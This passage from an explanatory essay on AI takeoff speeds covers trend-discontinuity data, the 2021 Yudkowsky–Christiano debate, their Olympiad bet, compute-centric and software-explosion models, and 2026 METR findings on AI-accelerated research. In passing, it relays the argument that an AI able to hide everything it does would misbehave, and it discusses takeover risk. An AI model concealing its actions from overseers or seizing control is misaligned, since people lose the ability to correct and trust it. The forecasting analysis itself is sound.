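Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one clear jump equal to a century or more of progress. AI Impacts picked most of the trends because they looked likely to be discontinuous, so that share is more like an upper limit than an estimate for technology in general. The group treated its results as a starting point for thinking about AI that other evidence could change, and did not conclude that AI progress would be smooth. It found no jump of even ten years of progress in chess program ratings from 1984 to 2018, or in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won a major contest in 2012.

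One pattern in the data supports Christiano's answer about chimps. Trends in particular features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. Trends closer to what a product was for, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, averaged only 0.3. This fits his claim that progress is steadier on the things people are trying to improve, although only six trends were of the second kind.

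The results also depend on which trend people expect. The size of British warships had many discontinuities if the expected trend was linear or exponential, but none of more than ten years' progress if it was hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate kept rising. So two people could agree on every measurement of AI progress and still disagree about whether it was continuous.

### The 2021 dialogue

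In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay section by section, and then the two argued directly. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), is heated, and the two often misunderstand each other, but their main disagreement is fairly clear. Yudkowsky agreed that something slightly worse than AGI would come first, but denied that it would have nearly as much impact.

He gave several reasons. AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, added only a little to existing AI techniques but broke the trend in Go. As far as he knew, nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of the same ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. A small improvement could also change what an AI has reason to do. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing should behave well, but one that can hide everything can misbehave. He thought self-improvement would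 make such thresholds even sharper.

Yudkowsky also expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep weaker AI from doing much for the economy. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time if approval takes months. He mainly expected world output to keep growing around 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

Christiano argued that if people take about a year to make AI twice as useful, AI should begin to outpace them when it can do the same in about a year. Yudkowsky's scenario seemed to require that AI contribute little until it could double its own abilities in seconds, and Christiano asked why it would take that long to overtake human researchers. He proposed instead that AI would at some point double the speed of AI research, then perhaps double it again in six months, and again in three. His "slow" takeoff thus ends in something very like Good's intelligence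 explosion, and the disagreement was largely about the years before it.

They also disagreed about what AlphaGo showed. Christiano thought sudden gains were easier in areas where people had spent little money. He expected companies to have put trillions of dollars into AI by the time AGI was close, leaving fewer easy improvements for one laboratory to find. Yudkowsky said his view of the future more or less ruled out spending on that scale.

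Christiano allowed for exceptions. He thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then changed their minds, because they would suddenly start using capabilities that had built up in the meantime.

He was also much less certain than his role in the debate suggests. He put the chance of fast takeoff, by his own output definition, at about 30%, though *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his estimate as about a third. In his later comments on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, he raised it to between 40% and 50%. Most of that probability was for cases close to the boundary, like those in the table above. He had become more doubtful about much more abrupt scenarios, which are closer to Yudkowsky's view, and put them below 10%.

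### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a prediction they disagreed on that would be settled before it was too late to matter. They chose whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students, by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from February 2022, Christiano recorded his probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem.

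No money was at stake. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal twice the probability Christiano had, so that outcome would give him one "bit" of credit, meaning that someone who had trusted both men equally would then give him twice as much weight. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% for that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano admitted that neither had thought about the question very carefully and that it would be reasonable for others to change their views less than this.

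Yudkowsky won the bet. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that in July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. Both solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. The Olympiad's president confirmed Google's score, and three former medalists graded OpenAI's answers for the company. Christiano later confirmed the result for a prediction market on the bet.

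He had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50% and make him expect powerful AI sooner. It would suggest that engineering effort and social factors, more than the slow, smooth improvement from larger models, had limited AI progress. Before the 2025 contest, he wrote in a comment on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He had thought that a more traditional theorem-proving program was most likely to win, and that a language model was very unlikely to solve the hard problems that need an improvised approach.

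The bet came about after Yudkowsky named several things he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. They included the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, and someone spending $10 trillion on training a single model. Christiano did not expect anyone to spend that much until after people had faced the danger from AI. He was happy to bet on economic growth, but it was hard to find terms under which Yudkowsky could collect before the world ended.

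The bet is better evidence about who could forecast AI's progress in mathematics than about takeoff. Christiano had warned that theorem proving had attracted little investment and had almost no trend to extrapolate, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. The result may not have been very surprising by the time it came. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that AI systems could already solve easy and medium problems at this level.

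### Three meanings of "slow"

People can take "slow takeoff" to mean that powerful AI will arrive late, that the takeoff will last a long time, or that progress will follow a smooth curve. Any of these can be true without the others. Christiano mostly meant that progress would be smooth, but one reader told him the term reminded them of science fiction in which human-level robots have been around for decades.

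The confusion about dates is worse, because a slow takeoff can mean that AI changes the world sooner. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2040. In a slow takeoff the economy might start to boom in 2034, while in a fast one it might look fairly normal until 2040. Christiano used this comparison to argue that slower takeoff means faster progress. Yudkowsky called the comparison disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later too. If they expect it in 2050, with a boom from 2044, then AI changes the world later in their scenario than in a fast takeoff in 2040. Christiano's point holds only if superintelligence arrives on the same date in both scenarios.

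Raemon, a LessWrong writer, complained that "slow" was a bad name for something that might happen sooner, and suggested "smooth" and "sharp" takeoff instead. Barnett used "continuous" for a takeoff roughly in line with past trends, but some readers preferred "gradual" or "incremental" because a mathematically continuous curve can still rise steeply. For example, if an AI's ability doubled every month, it would follow a smooth curve and be 4,096 times as great after a year.

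Scott Alexander made the same point in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. The face of Everest is continuous, with no point much higher than the point a millimeter away, but nobody should want to ski down it. "Smooth" at least doesn't suggest that there will be plenty of time, but anyone who uses it still needs to give a start, an end and a number of months or years.

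## How are takeoff speeds named and measured now?

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which measures takeoff speed in years instead of describing it with an adjective like "hard" or "slow". It measures the time from when AI can do 20% of the tasks in the economy, weighted by economic value, to when it can do 100%. Davidson's central estimate was about three years.

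"Can do" means that the AI is capable enough, whether or not anyone has put it to work. Scott Alexander explained on Astral Codex Ten that an AI might understand plumbing perfectly and still need a robot body to fix a pipe. A takeoff could therefore finish by Davidson's measure before world output had doubled even once, whereas Christiano's 2018 definition is based on such doublings.

### Davidson's model

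The model ranks AIs by "effective compute", the amount of calculation used to train them, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result from half the calculation, the same chips provide twice the effective compute. The most important input for takeoff speed is how much more effective compute the 100% AI needs than the 20% AI. Davidson estimated this gap at one to nine powers of ten, most likely around four, or a factor of 10,000. The evidence for this was weak. The brains of more and less able people differ by less than a factor of ten, which suggests a small gap, while the limited improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 suggests a large one.

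How quickly developers cross the gap depends on spending, chips and algorithms, and AI can speed up all three. Impressive systems attract investors, who pay for larger training runs. AI also does a growing share of the research.

Davidson gave a rough example of what this could mean once AGI exists. If 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Suppose a doubling takes a hundred times as much work by the time AGI arrives, or 4 million researcher-years, because researchers have already found the easier improvements. Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so a tenth of the computers that trained the AGI could run about 100 million copies. Shared equally among them, the work comes to about two weeks each, though Davidson's own figure was about a month.

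This assumes the copies don't duplicate each other's work or wait for anything. The full model has a penalty for doing research in parallel, and a parameter, ρ, for how much the tasks that AI can't do slow down the rest of the work. A negative ρ means these bottlenecks matter a lot. Davidson used −0.5, based on the most similar cases in economics.

In the central scenario, AGI arrives around 2043 and superintelligence follows within 1 to 12 months. Alexander tried other settings, and most of them changed the date without removing the acceleration, though the model's "conservative" settings did remove it.

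Davidson's dates already look too late. He guessed that investors would start taking AI seriously in about 2034, which Alexander thought far too conservative even in 2023. Algorithms have since improved by something like 200% a year, several times the rate such forecasts had assumed. If Davidson was right about the size of the gap, which is still a guess, faster progress would also shorten the three-year takeoff. It is hard to say whether AI has already passed the 20% mark.

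### Software that improves software

Davidson later moved to Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought popularized the term "software intelligence explosion" for runaway progress in which AI improves AI software without needing more computer chips. This progress could be very fast because developers can copy new software immediately but need years to build a chip factory.

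In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson argue that the answer depends largely on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. With twice the research speed, it therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long. The doublings get shorter only if r is greater than 1.

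The table illustrates this with a first doubling that takes six months. The calculations are not Forethought's.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Fifth doubling | First five doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times | 32 years | 49 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 12 months | 44 months |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3.8 months | 24 months |
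| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 0.8 months | 14 months |

The lowest and highest values of r come from Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a central estimate of 1.2. That range covers almost every outcome from a stall to an explosion. They thought there was about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of ordinary progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten years' progress in that time. Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated that r was a little below 1 for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records of both effort and results.

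The main objection is that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run. In the simplest economic model, if researchers and experiments matter equally, doubling the number of researchers without adding chips makes research only about 1.4 times as fast. Each doubling then takes less time than the last only if r is above 2, which is well above the central estimate. Better software can also let experiments use less computing power, which weakens the objection, but less so if researchers can only learn what they need from full-sized training runs.

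Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, raised a different problem. In models like this one, any r above 1 makes software infinitely efficient by a definite date. The example in the table, with an r of 1.2, gets there after about 4.6 years. Nobody expects this literally, but Ord showed that even approaching it requires the "generation time", the time each round of building a better AI takes, to shrink rapidly toward zero. If every new AI takes at least a month to train, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite. For example, an ability that squares itself at regular intervals goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000 and then to 100 million.

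Ord also pointed out that these models describe an explosion of efficiency. They count how many AI researchers the chips can run, but leave out any increase in each one's intelligence. Ord thought they might therefore be a lower bound, because developers could work on both efficiency and intelligence.

### Factories and physical technology

An industrial explosion is runaway growth of physical production once AI and robots can build more AI and robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also for Forethought, describes how this might happen. At first, AI would mostly direct human workers. Later, robots would build the factories that make more robots, and production could double as quickly as those factories could copy themselves, perhaps in about a year to begin with. This growth would be obvious in world output, where a software explosion might hardly show up.

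In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed a measure that covers both. Cotra asked readers to imagine that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. The measure is how many years of progress, at the pace of the last 20 years or so, those fields would then make in each calendar year.

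On the fast view, software improves for some months while physical technology changes little, and the resulting AI then achieves centuries of progress in months or days. On the slow view, AI must also automate mining, chipmaking and the rest of its supply chain before the feedback becomes strong. Physical technology speeds up earlier and more gradually, but the world still becomes unrecognizable within years. Cotra suspected that most people who aren't worried about AI expect no takeoff, because they think automated science would be only modestly faster or would just keep progress from slowing down.

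This measure makes it easier to see why takeoff speed matters. A country with a six-month lead in AI could probably impose its will on everyone else if that lead is worth centuries of weapons research, but probably not if it is worth only a year or two. Cotra also noticed that people with the shortest timelines often use a weak definition of AGI, which makes their takeoffs look longer because they start counting earlier.

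### The companies' vocabulary

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) divides the future into four cases, according to whether AGI comes soon or late and whether the step from there to more powerful systems is slow or fast. Many at the company thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". They reasoned that computer chips would accumulate during a long wait, so the first AGI could suddenly expand onto all of them. This argument for building AGI soon is weaker if the companies trying to do so are also buying chips as fast as they can.

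In January 2025, Altman told Reddit users that a fast takeoff seemed more plausible to him than it had a couple of years before. That June, he announced in *The Gentle Singularity* that takeoff had started, and he called AI's help with AI research a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's 2023 document had counted takeoff from the first AGI, so Altman had also moved the starting point.

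Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a numerical threshold in its safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that to meet it, AI capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as in the best sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause of the speedup.

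In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put its central estimate just below two, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. By November Anthropic was telling potential investors that it might "imminently" meet that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed it.

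### What METR measured

Alongside that review, in November 2026, METR published a more detailed investigation. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving at about 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports. They measured improvement with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

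The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the data are analyzed. The benchmarks' well-specified tasks may also not be a good guide to messier work.

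Outsiders can't check the most important part of the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The 80% figure in particular rests on METR's judgment. Still, METR took no payment from Anthropic, and the result surprised people who knew the subject well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

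The finding is about the speed of AI research, so we can infer little from it about takeoffs defined by world output. It also isn't a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition, which counts only jumps of ten years or more, because a year at double speed puts AI one year ahead of its earlier trend. Mowshowitz observed that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, with ordinary progress before and after. With Anthropic's unreleased models included, progress looks more like a steady acceleration.

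METR's result is most relevant to the software intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show that r is above 1. AI can double the pace of research even if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. An explosion depends on the pace continuing to rise once AI does most of the work. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising over the next year, but also reported that AI couldn't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

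Cotra argued that a doubling is more impressive than it sounds. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so doubling the total means finding better algorithms perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both experiments and labor. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips grows no faster than before, labor has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. The easy ideas also run out sooner, so Cotra's estimate, which was very uncertain, was ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. A tenfold speedup would be like giving each researcher ten days of work time per calendar day, which is much better than giving them nine colleagues.

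The novelist and technologist Ramez Naam would not have found partial automation very alarming. In *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014), he pointed out that companies such as Intel already used thousands of clever people and powerful computers to design better computers, without setting off a runaway. He also thought that building a mind twice as intelligent would probably be more than twice as hard. METR's result is some evidence against the comparison with Intel, since progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up without faster growth in computing. It doesn't refute Naam's second argument, which is about how steeply the difficulty rises later.

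### Forecasts after the report

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, revised its predictions within days. It had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research that year, and had since moved its forecasts later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's figures implied a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI alone, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

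All of the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would then rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. A timeline is the date of the first milestone, while takeoff is the period between the two, which by these forecasts has a good chance of lasting only months.

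The group used several methods to forecast when a superhuman researcher would arrive. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gives a date by the end of 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the group's full model that match METR's speed-up gives February 2027. These forecasts aren't independent, since several rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own data, and the forecasters couldn't settle why their model had been wrong. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought a superhuman researcher in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not, and complained that people should have changed their minds months earlier.

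In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. He thought the risk of AI taking over in that time was closer to 10% than to 1%. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, his main short-term worry was that automation would rapidly increase the quantity and quality of labor going into AI research.

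This is far from what most people imagine when they hear that Christiano believed in slow takeoff, and it might not even be slow by his own definition. The world economy is still growing at a few percent a year, so if superintelligence came in 2027 and world output doubled during 2028, there would have been no four-year doubling first, and the takeoff would be fast. If output didn't double in a single year until the mid-2030s, there might still be time for a slow takeoff.

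Other forecasters changed their views less. In a conversation with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, but both agreed that even a 20% chance was high enough that society needed a plan.

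Earlier in 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues had recommended in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, that independent experts test influential takeoff models as rigorously as climate models. They also wanted AI companies to track how much AI speeds up their research, in a form they could share with outsiders. METR's investigation was a step toward this, but so much of the evidence is redacted that other forecasters still have to take its central estimate largely on trust.
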